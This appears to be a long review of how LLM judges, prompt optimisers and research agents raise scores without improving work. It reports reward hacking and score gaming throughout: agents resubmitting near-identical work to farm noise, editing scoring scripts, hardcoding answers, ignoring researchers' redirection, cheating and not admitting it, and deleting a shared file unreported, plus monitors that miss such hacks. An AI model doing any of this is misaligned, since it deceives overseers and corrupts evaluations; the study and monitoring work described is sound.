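In an early prototype, the optimiser rewrote the code judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The proxy score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, the parser failed, and the harness silently entered a 3 for every quality. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step promoted the broken prompt.

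A constant rating can have a lower error than a working judge. Suppose three repositories have reference ratings of 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them perfectly, but its mean absolute error is 1. A parser that always enters 3 has an error of only 0.67, although its ratings don't distinguish between the repositories. The default that won had the same advantage, because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the working judge's frequent 4s and 5s.

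This fault is easy to spot because every repository has the same rating and the log contains a parsing error for each one. Checking the correlation with the reference ratings would also have exposed it, since the correlation is undefined when every rating is the same. Wahi credits a human audit with the discovery in one place but lists the incident among automatic rejections in another.

#### Defaults and parsers

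Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much a parser's default rule for answers it can't read can change a score. They examined the scoring code of eight published benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions about images. For each benchmark, they kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only that rule.

One benchmark has questions about whether industrial parts are defective, and its harness matches an unreadable answer to the option closest in spelling. When a model answered a yes-or-no question with "The object is a nail", the harness counted this as a correct "Yes". One model scored 65.6% accuracy under this rule, compared with 44.4% when unreadable answers counted as wrong. A second model scored 74.1%, compared with 52.2%. Three other models gave clear option letters and scored the same under both rules.

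Human readers then checked 110 of the unreadable answers without knowing the correct option. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the spelling rule marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the right answer in words.

A high share of outputs for which the parser used its default is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that scores are inflated. In one benchmark the parser failed on 54% to 69% of answers, but this added nothing to the scores because the default counted those answers as wrong. The parser can also affect scores when it rarely or never uses its default. One reasoning model never triggered the default, yet its accuracy was 68.9% if the parser kept the first option letter in the response and 78.4% if it kept the last. These results come from single evaluations of small open models. An optimiser working under the same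 rules could gain 20 points from a prompt that only made answers unreadable to the parser.

*Position* (2026), an account of building a 3,700-line harness, describes a mismatch between two of the harness's components. One component's default hid the verdict computed by the other, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Automated tests and inspection of the outputs missed the fault, and the developers found it only by analysing the database.

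Exposed answers also inflated Wahi's scores. Agents scored 100% on a contract suite when they could access the answers, compared with 68.1% when they could not. The perfect score included passing a faulty case that no honest analysis could pass.

#### Correct work that scores badly

Scoring faults can lower a score as well as raise it. In one of Wahi's runs, the old prompt had asked for a single object and the new one asked for a list of findings. The findings were correct, but the scoring script couldn't read a list, so the run either crashed or scored 0%. If a score drops to zero while the outputs still look sensible, the harness is probably at fault.

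A stricter metric caused a less obvious failure. To pass on extraction, a quoted passage had to overlap sufficiently with the passage that a human reviewer had marked:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage ≥ 0.5

If the reviewer marked 40 distinct words and the model quoted only the 18 that mattered, the overlap would be 0.45 and the correct extraction would fail. An optimiser can raise this score by making the model quote more boilerplate. A sign of this fault is a group of failed cases that a human reader would pass.

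*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models, found that repairing faults in the evaluation pipeline could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

#### The deleted tax rules

The most damaging incident began with the reference labels, which a program generated from human reviewers' decisions about whether each contract clause broke the rules. The program searched the records for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, it labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

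One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The model correctly reported the omission, but the agreement was labelled "compliant", so the judge marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the correct report as an error and removed the tax rules from the prompt. The pipeline's output then matched the labels more often, but it no longer reliably found missing tax clauses.

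The fault was visible in the label, which contradicted the reviewer's comment, and in a comparison of the old and new prompts, which showed that the optimiser had deleted rules a tax specialist would recognise as correct. Judged by the score alone, the pipeline seemed to be improving. Wahi doesn't report how many labels the program reversed or how many violations the altered prompt missed, so the incident shows that optimising against faulty labels can make a pipeline worse, but not by how much.

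#### Stock phrases

The optimiser also found a fault that nobody had planted. The judge that compared the model's rationales with those of the human reviewers gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every rationale began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

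By this account, the whole 56.9-point gain is part of the proxy gap. A held-out set marked by the same judge would have shown much the same gain, since the preamble appears in every rationale. But the preamble is easy to see in the outputs. A team can count the phrases that become much more common between the first version and the tuned one, then remove them and check whether the scores fall.

The measurement is rougher than the percentages suggest. Wahi gives no figures for precision. No set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, and none of the ten suites is a suitable size, so the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases or from several suites combined. The starting score may also have been too low. In another case, the judge failed a correct rationale for lacking a standard phrase, although the model and the reviewer agreed on the clause and the verdict.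 Some of the new passes may therefore be sound rationales that the judge had previously failed for their wording.

#### Marks for appearance

The code judge tended to score tidy code too high. It gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the service repeatedly reserved memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. A human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a component that never closed its event subscriptions, while the expert gave it 2. It gave 4 to a library that contained passwords and discarded every error without reporting it, and its comment approvingly described this error handling as defensive.

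In the third case, the judge found the relevant code but misjudged its effect, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped. A contract judge made the opposite mistake and gave a trivial error too much weight. One clause contained both a prohibited 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The model reported the term, but the judge failed the model for not reporting the semicolon.

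A team can detect leniency by subtracting the human marks from the judge's marks and checking whether the errors run in the same direction. To find out whether the judge misjudged importance, someone has to read its comments on failed cases. Both checks require human marks. The compliance suites record only pass or fail, so Wahi couldn't measure the size of any leniency there.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

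Wahi tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its instructions. After each round, the judge rated all 54 repositories, and Wahi counted how often its rating exactly matched the reference rating.

| Round | Change | Exact matches (of 54) | Agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
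| 3 | Maximum ratings for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum ratings for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the sixth round, which put the rationale before the score and left the rubric's wording unchanged, brought a clear improvement. A language model generates text in order, so the rationale can affect the score only if it comes first.

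Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge's output work better than advice about what to value. The table is weak evidence for a general rule. The last round gained five matches over the fifth and only three over the original rubric. Even if just five ratings changed between the last two rounds and all five became correct, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The fall in mean absolute error makes a real effect more plausible, but each round was a single run, and Wahi tested only one output constraint. Asking for the rationale first takes almost no effort, so a team can reasonably do it on this evidence and check the effect on its own cases.

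The reference ratings are a larger problem. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the repositories. The ratings for the other 39 came from a model tuned to come within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings. If this model shared some of the judge's leniency, a change that made the judge stricter and more accurate could have lowered the judge's agreement with the reference ratings. The failure of rounds 2 to 5 therefore doesn't show that better rubrics can't help.

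The same weakness affects Wahi's example of overfitting. A judge prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched the ratings for 12 of them (80%), but for only 28 of all 54. If engineers rated the 15 tuning cases and a model rated the other 39, as seems likely, the prompt matched 16 of those 39, or 41%. The drop is too large to put down to chance, and overfitting probably explains part of it, but part may come from disagreement between the engineers and the model. Elsewhere, Wahi gives the number of tuning cases as 10.

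### How far to trust the field report

The report is most useful as a record of faults that can happen. Its only author, Wahi, built the system and argues for its design. The suites contain between 9 and 100 cases, though most have fewer than 20, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi says repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case, but on a suite of nine cases that is 11 percentage points. All the models belong to one family, and outsiders can't rerun the work because the systems are private.

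The eleven faults also came to light during other work. Wahi didn't search for them systematically, so their number can't be used to estimate how common each is. In roughly fifty rounds of optimisation, PROCTOR's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. PROCTOR's own LLM reviewer had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. During the largest run, with 100 cases, the checks rejected nothing and the scores improved, which Wahi describes as the ordinary case.

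### Controlled tests of judge bias

Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they introduced the biases themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with scores from a larger LLM judge. In each run, they added 0.5 to the score of any answer that had one chosen feature: particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a set format. They recorded the score without the bonus separately as their measure of quality. They tested each of the four features on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions, which gave eight combinations.

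In six of the eight, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total mark kept rising while the mark without the bonus fell or levelled off. The model had no information about the bonus beyond the marks. On separate benchmarks for the two tasks, all six exploiting models did worse than a model trained without any bonus:

| Training | Instruction benchmark | Health benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
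| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 43.2 |

The results support Wahi's claim that an optimiser can discover a judge's bias without being pointed to it. Unlike the stock-phrase incident, they also provide evidence that the model lost ability. But they show that an optimiser doesn't always discover the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced the rewarded feature in the two remaining combinations, and that longer training might have changed the outcome.

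How soon exploitation began depended on the bias. Particular words and blessings became prevalent after 68 to 116 training steps, while self-praise took at least 460. The features that appeared early were the ones that already tended to accompany good answers, so training for quality also made them more common. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it suggests that the earliest faults may also be the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

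Exploitation was easiest to detect by comparing outputs over time. An agent that compared early and late outputs detected it in all six runs, whereas monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three. A second LLM judge was less reliable. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, the model trained to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's judge may have rewarded the same habits.

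This experiment is still quite different from PROCTOR. Its bonus was large and easy to trigger, and its optimiser retrained the model instead of editing a prompt.

#### Biases that nobody planted

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges with naturally occurring faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models marked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three frontier models rejected.

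With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The better judge reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something it only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one.

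Self-praise also appears without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers claiming to be correct could win high marks from a judge. The researchers searched for such claims and had another model re-mark the answers, which lowered the scores. At one stage of training, all eight answers to the same question received full marks in 41% of cases, so in those cases the score could not separate good answers from bad ones.

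A judge can also apply a rubric correctly but reward worse answers because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the better judge, models marking without the rubric preferred the untrained version. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training for medical consultation raised the score for covering expected content by 5 points and lowered the score for appropriateness by 28. Two judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model for medical consultation, but both preferred the trained one for dialogue and writing. The signs of this fault are longer answers and falling scores on criteria the rubric omits.

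#### Evidence from prompt optimisation

Two studies of prompt editing are more reassuring. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) took ten prompts from each of two optimisers that had used Llama 3.3 as their judge. It then had judges from other model families re-score the same outputs. The set that originally led, 4.68 to 4.50, stayed ahead with every judge. Its lead therefore wasn't specific to Llama 3.3, although all the judges could share a bias, such as favouring longer answers.

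*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) compared a lenient judge with a strict one on legal questions. Prompts tuned for the strict judge tended to be narrow and overfit, while those tuned for the lenient judge transferred better to the other judge. This complicates Wahi's concern about leniency, because a lenient judge may score answers poorly and still be useful for tuning more general prompts, provided that its leniency doesn't depend on something easy to imitate.

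### Judges that pass failed runs

Judges also grade whole runs by AI agents, such as an attempt to change a customer's flight. An agent may write a confident final message after the booking has failed, and a judge that relies on that message will pass the run. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-crediting and presents RubricForge, a method meant to reduce it.

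RubricForge uses the GEPA optimiser to rewrite a judge's rubric, starting from a generic one. It scores each rubric by the judge's agreement with the known outcomes of labelled runs. The new rubrics describe visible signs of success and failure. The main experiment used simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where a program checks the final state of the database. There were 85 runs for rewriting the rubric, 26 for choosing one and 62 for the final test, with no task in more than one group. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, served as both agent and judge.

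Of the 62 test runs, 10 succeeded and 52 failed. The fifth column below shows how many failed runs a judge would pass on average if it chose the same number of runs at random.

| Rubric | Runs passed | Successful runs passed (of 10) | Failed runs passed (of 52) | Failed runs passed by random choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 11 | 2 | 9 | 9.2 | 0.03 |
| RubricForge | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6.7 | 0.09 |
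| Generic with four examples | 20 | 3 | 17 | 16.8 | −0.02 |

The false-pass rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a reduction of a third, or three runs, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. The difference in agreement between the two judges wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.248). In a second test, on simulated online shopping, the judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs with the new rubric and 23 with the generic one.

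None of the rubrics made this judge much better than chance at telling success from failure, and RubricForge's lower false-pass rate came almost entirely from passing fewer runs. A judge that failed every run would have a false-pass rate of zero and would agree with the true outcome in 83.9% of the test runs, compared with 77.4% for RubricForge.

RubricForge chooses its rubric by agreement, the same weakness that let PROCTOR's broken prompt win. Of the 26 runs used to choose the rubric, 22 had failed, so a rubric that failed every run would have scored 22, while the winning rubric scored 20. RubricForge counts an unreadable reply as a fail, which is safer than passing it, but a rubric that made every reply unreadable would also have scored 22. Keeping the output-format instructions separate from the rubric, as RubricForge does, makes this accident less likely. Choosing by kappa instead of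 agreement would remove the incentive to fail every run.

Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is worse than a false fail because a false pass releases a broken agent, while a false fail only leads to a retry. This is reasonable for a final check before release. Inside an optimisation loop, false fails also do damage because they lead the optimiser to change correct behaviour, as happened with the deleted tax rules.

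In one of the three runs that RubricForge caught, the booking tool reported that the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent described the savings from a downgrade that it never made. A team can look for this kind of over-crediting without knowing the true outcome, because the run's record shows that the final message conflicts with what the tools returned.

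## Supervising agents that run their own experiments against a score

A prompt optimiser changes only a pipeline's instructions. An AI agent can also edit the code, choose the analysis, run experiments for days and write the report, so it has more ways both to improve the work and to raise the score without improving it. Agents run by Arcadia Impact resubmitted near-identical work until noise in the scoring favoured them. Anthropic required its agents to improve several benchmarks at once, and they found methods that also worked on tests they had never seen. Supervisors can't yet rely on an agent's own account, or on another model's reading of its log, to tell whether a run improved the work or only the score.

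### From editing code to choosing the analysis

The simplest of these agents works in a loop much like GEPA's. It reads the results of earlier experiments, edits the code or the method, measures the score, and undoes the change unless the score has risen. A popular example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. As with prompts, the score of the winning version tends to overstate how well it performs.

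The risks grow when the agent also chooses the analysis and writes the report. Suppose the transcript pipeline matches the coders on 240 of 300 transcripts, or 80%. The agent drops 50 transcripts as "unclear", 30 of which are mismatches. Agreement rises to 220 of 250, or 88%, although the pipeline hasn't changed. The exclusion may look like routine data cleaning in the agent's report, or may not appear there. A held-out set reveals the inflated agreement only if someone other than the agent decides which transcripts in that set count.

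Agents that run their own experiments can game the score they are asked to improve. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that gave agents the paper, code and data of published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. The agents seriously gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. They reported results for a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose between models, altered the scoring script or wrote the answers directly into the code. Published research code often lacks a fixed test set or a clear definition of the metric, so some of this may have been confusion.

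For the main study, Zhong and colleagues repaired the benchmarks, kept the test data out of the agents' reach, and had separate agents compute the scores and audit the logs. The auditors found no gaming in any run. Because the team made all these changes at once, the study can't show which mattered most.

### Arcadia Impact's three runs

In 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, published three case studies of agents doing safety research. A typical run had four to six Claude agents, called workers, and lasted about 16 hours. The workers made a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The harness scored every submission on data withheld from the workers and posted the score on a shared leaderboard. Because the workers could use these scores to choose their next steps, the hidden data served as a tuning set.

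The simplest task was to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply a missing member from the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But a closer look at individual workers showed that one had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another dismissed the public practice score as uninformative and tuned directly against the leaderboard. A third concluded that the leaderboard was mostly noise, then made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to exploit that noise.

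Arcadia calls this last tactic lottery-farming, and it deliberately exploits the luck that inflates a winning prompt's score. Arcadia found that such lapses did little harm to this run overall.

In the next task, the workers had to plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. Submissions reached the top of the scale almost at once. The workers then independently built harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to install backdoors that ordinary further training didn't remove. Arcadia considers this by far its most successful run. It believes the workers pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their scores.

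A repeat with one fewer worker had much the same result. But the task in both runs made it easy to devise a harder test, since a worker only had to train the model more aggressively and check whether the backdoor was still there. Agents labelling interviews for a moral concept would have no comparable test. The workers' descriptions of their experiments also became so cryptic over the run that Arcadia had trouble verifying the work.

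The last task was to collect evidence and write an essay arguing that AI safety researchers had adopted Claude's opinions through their conversations with it. An LLM judge scored the essay. The workers quickly learned how the judge behaved, decided that its scores were noisy, and kept resubmitting the same essay, whose content had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the workers kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

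A longer repeat with a different Claude model and no intervention had the same result. Arcadia admits that setting the essay's conclusion in advance may have made things worse, because the workers could have inferred that misrepresenting evidence was acceptable.

### Asking the agent what it is doing

Arcadia calls its best tool for analysing runs a check-in. The researchers copy a worker's conversation in the middle of a run and ask the copy what it is working on. Another model then rates the answer and the worker's behaviour on a scale from 0 (the worker aims only to raise the measurement) to 100 (it aims for the outcome the researchers wanted). Arcadia found the lapses in the first task by looking at where the ratings fell. It also used rising ratings to find stretches of real work in the repeat of the essay task, which the researcher had written off. One worker that restarted with an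 empty conversation began collecting data from an online forum, but went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard.

A check-in is largely a self-report, and Arcadia warns that the model can lie. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models admitted their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time when asked. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, researchers who ask a worker whether it would behave differently without competition hint that competition has distorted its work.

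Arcadia found the lapses by looking where the ratings had dropped, so the published cases can't show how many lapses left the ratings unchanged. The record of submissions is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the worker reporting honestly. A simple program can flag ten submissions in a row that differ only in their random seed. Check-ins are probably most useful for deciding which parts of a long log to read.

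### Anthropic's automated researchers

A similar loop had much better results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. Teams of five agents tried to train unwanted behaviours out of small open models. The ten behaviours, or "alignment failures", included deception, caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, surveyed earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model.

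For each behaviour, the score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, so a method that raises a benchmark from 0.5 to 0.7 closes 0.4 of the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore can't score well by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another.

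For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke the unwanted behaviour in conversation and then rates it. For power seeking and privacy, the unseen test was another part of a benchmark the agents had worked on, so it was a weaker test of transfer.

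The winning methods also weakened instruction following, which the score didn't measure. It fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for all ten. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with 200 test prompts, their check on instruction following could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

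#### When the agents had only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues then gave one team a single benchmark for hidden instructions. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks the team hadn't seen. An ordinary average of the three results would still have been about 20%, while the geometric mean would have been zero.

The researchers repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the other benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero. The agents also found that they could easily score well by making the model refuse more of everything. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted.

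#### The top of the leaderboard

To see how well the leaderboard predicted behaviour in the audit, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks for two of the ten behaviours. Lower ratings are better:

| Method | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
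| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner was no better than the median method, and the lowest-ranked method had a positive score but left the model worse than it was without training. Four methods per behaviour are too few to show whether the benefit stops growing above the middle or only grows more slowly.

Luck is one likely reason, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. The resulting upward bias in scores also affects the study's comparison with people. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which 28 experienced researchers proposed methods. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

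The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor that read the logs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in search of a better score, as Arcadia's workers did. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

### Comparing the score with human preferences

Both studies used software to determine whether the work had improved. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compares an agent's score with the preferences of ordinary readers. Prolific sells access to research participants and supplied those in this study, so it has a commercial interest in finding that human judgement is worth paying for.

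An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 used autoresearch to train a small chatbot. Its score was the share of answer pairs on which the trained chatbot favoured the same answer as GPT-4, and an untrained chatbot scores 0.5 by construction. The agent had 50 experiments, five of which failed before they started. Afterwards, a researcher spent about five minutes asking the same model to take stock and propose something new, which led to two more training recipes. Prolific then collected 1,507 comparisons from 305 people:

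| Recipe | Agent's score | Preferred over the untrained chatbot (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A: standard recipe from the loop | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2 to 61.0) |
| B: the loop's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2 to 60.8) |
| C: first recipe from the conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6 to 74.2) |
| D: a larger version of C | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9 to 67.9) |

Across the four recipes, the rank correlation between the score and an overall human ranking was 0.80. The two rankings differed only in the order of C and D. With only four recipes, a random ordering would match the human ranking at least that well one time in six. People who compared C and D directly chose D 52.1% of the time (43.2% to 60.9%), so the study doesn't show which is better.

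Prolific thinks D learned GPT-4's preference for long, structured answers, which fits the known biases of LLM judges, but the overlapping intervals make this speculative. Three people judged each pair of answers, so the judgements aren't fully independent and the real margins are probably even wider. Prolific also retrained every recipe for longer before showing people the answers, so the scores in the table appear to describe different versions of the chatbots.

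The score did distinguish C and D from the loop's own recipes, and people agreed. The loop had got stuck. It once reached 0.508 but couldn't reproduce the result, because it kept or dropped each change after a single run. Its early notes also listed the training method later used in C as something to try, but it never did.

Prolific credits the researcher's prompt for the improvement, but the prompt was generic, and a program could have sent it. Zhong and colleagues tested something similar by giving agents a guide to finding ideas, rules for managing experiments, and an hourly list of questions, such as whether an expert would find the current work interesting. Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. This kind of prompt may therefore not require a human, although they didn't test the hourly questions separately.

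### Longer runs

Zhong and colleagues also ran two agents for three days instead of 12 hours. One task was to improve a model that forecasts how much carbon forests store. The published model had an error of 0.604. Both agents used the written aids, and the 12-hour and three-day runs were separate:

| Agent | Test error, 12-hour run | Validation error, three-day run | Test error, three-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
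| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.391 | 0.531 | 0.551 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 0.496 | 0.379 | 0.753 |

After nearly 40 hours without progress, Codex trained dozens of models and blended 1,449 sets of predictions to fit the validation data. Its error on those data fell by 37%, but its error on unseen test data rose by 25%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But they report the validation figure for the whole blend and the test figure for a single model, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.

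Extra time can also help. On a task about electricity grids, Codex spent its first day on conventional changes, then found a much better approach that cut the error by 99.5%. The researchers had made this task harder beforehand because an agent could have scored almost perfectly on the original by calling an exact solver, without improving the model. These four single runs show that more computing can make held-out results worse, but not how often it does.

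Agents may also stop doing useful work while a run continues. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports very long runs in which agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, they used no tools but still consumed compute. The paper's remedy is to store the results outside the agent and start each session with a fresh, short summary. In a test on optimising low-level code, each of the three runs with this design beat all nine without it.

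### Results without scientific reasoning

An agent can also get a good result without reasoning its way to it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals. They labelled each step in an agent's log, for example as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or revising a belief, and studied how the steps connected. The agent gathered evidence but didn't use it in 68% of the logs, made a claim it never tested in 53%, and revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%.

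Agents ignored evidence most often on routine workflows, in 82% of logs. They also performed best on these tasks, so their success rate couldn't be used to judge how they treated evidence. On tasks that required testing competing hypotheses, they ignored evidence in 60% of logs and succeeded less often. Poor reasoning may therefore do little harm until an agent meets a problem that a standard procedure can't solve.

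The figures describe GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling. A written log may also not reflect everything that affected the model's decision. In a newer study, *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models 36 long research tasks and found that their best solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques. This matches what Zhong and colleagues saw. However, it shows a lack of originality, which is a smaller fault than ignoring evidence, and an analysis pipeline may not need originality.

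### Finding exploits in an agent's log

People can't read every log, so supervisors often ask another model to do it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench to test how well this works. It contains 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research, all with reward hacking. The hacks occurred naturally in 41 logs, and for the other 128 the researchers had a model insert a hack and adjust the later output to fit. The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack, and the monitor has to identify that command.

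The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 64.9. On average it found 73% of the hacked commands in a log, and 30% of the commands it flagged were false positives. Muse Wonder scored 61.5, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53.

Identifying the hacked command is harder than judging whether a run contains a hack. Three auditors each caught all five gamed runs from Zhong and colleagues' pilot, but the gaming in those runs was blatant. HackBench has no honest logs, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 55% of the hacked commands in HackBench. The same model confirmed the cases counted in Anthropic's 2.4% figure, which is a reason to treat that figure as a minimum.

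### How often current models cheat

Two recent benchmarks measure how often models cheat when they can. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, plants a shortcut, such as a file of finished answers, in tasks from ten categories. The instructions don't expressly forbid using it, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). The benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Its definition of cheating is broader and includes the case of an agent that was asked to free up disk space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report it.

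The CheatBench rates below are from October 2026, as given in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The Gray Swan rates are from December, as given by Faisal and in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
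| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | – |
| Gemini | 75% | 62.8% (3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 75% | – |
| Grok | 78% | 10% or more (4.7) |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Gemini and Grok in both tests, but cheating rates depend heavily on the task and the instructions. Infobae reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, cheated in 5% of certain game tasks on CheatBench and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. For a team that wants to automate document analysis, the knowledge-work figure is more relevant than any overall average.

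AISI found lower rates in its cybersecurity tests, in which models had to stay within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% to 14.1% for four models, each run 475 times. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

Explicitly prohibiting cheating helps. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the cheating rate of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. Eight models still cheated successfully, and four cheated more after a warning.

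#### A lineage that hacked less

Optimising an agent for a score doesn't have to make it worse in this respect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite the code of a research agent 99 times over eight days. The research agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if it did better on private data that the research agent never saw. Seven rewrites passed.

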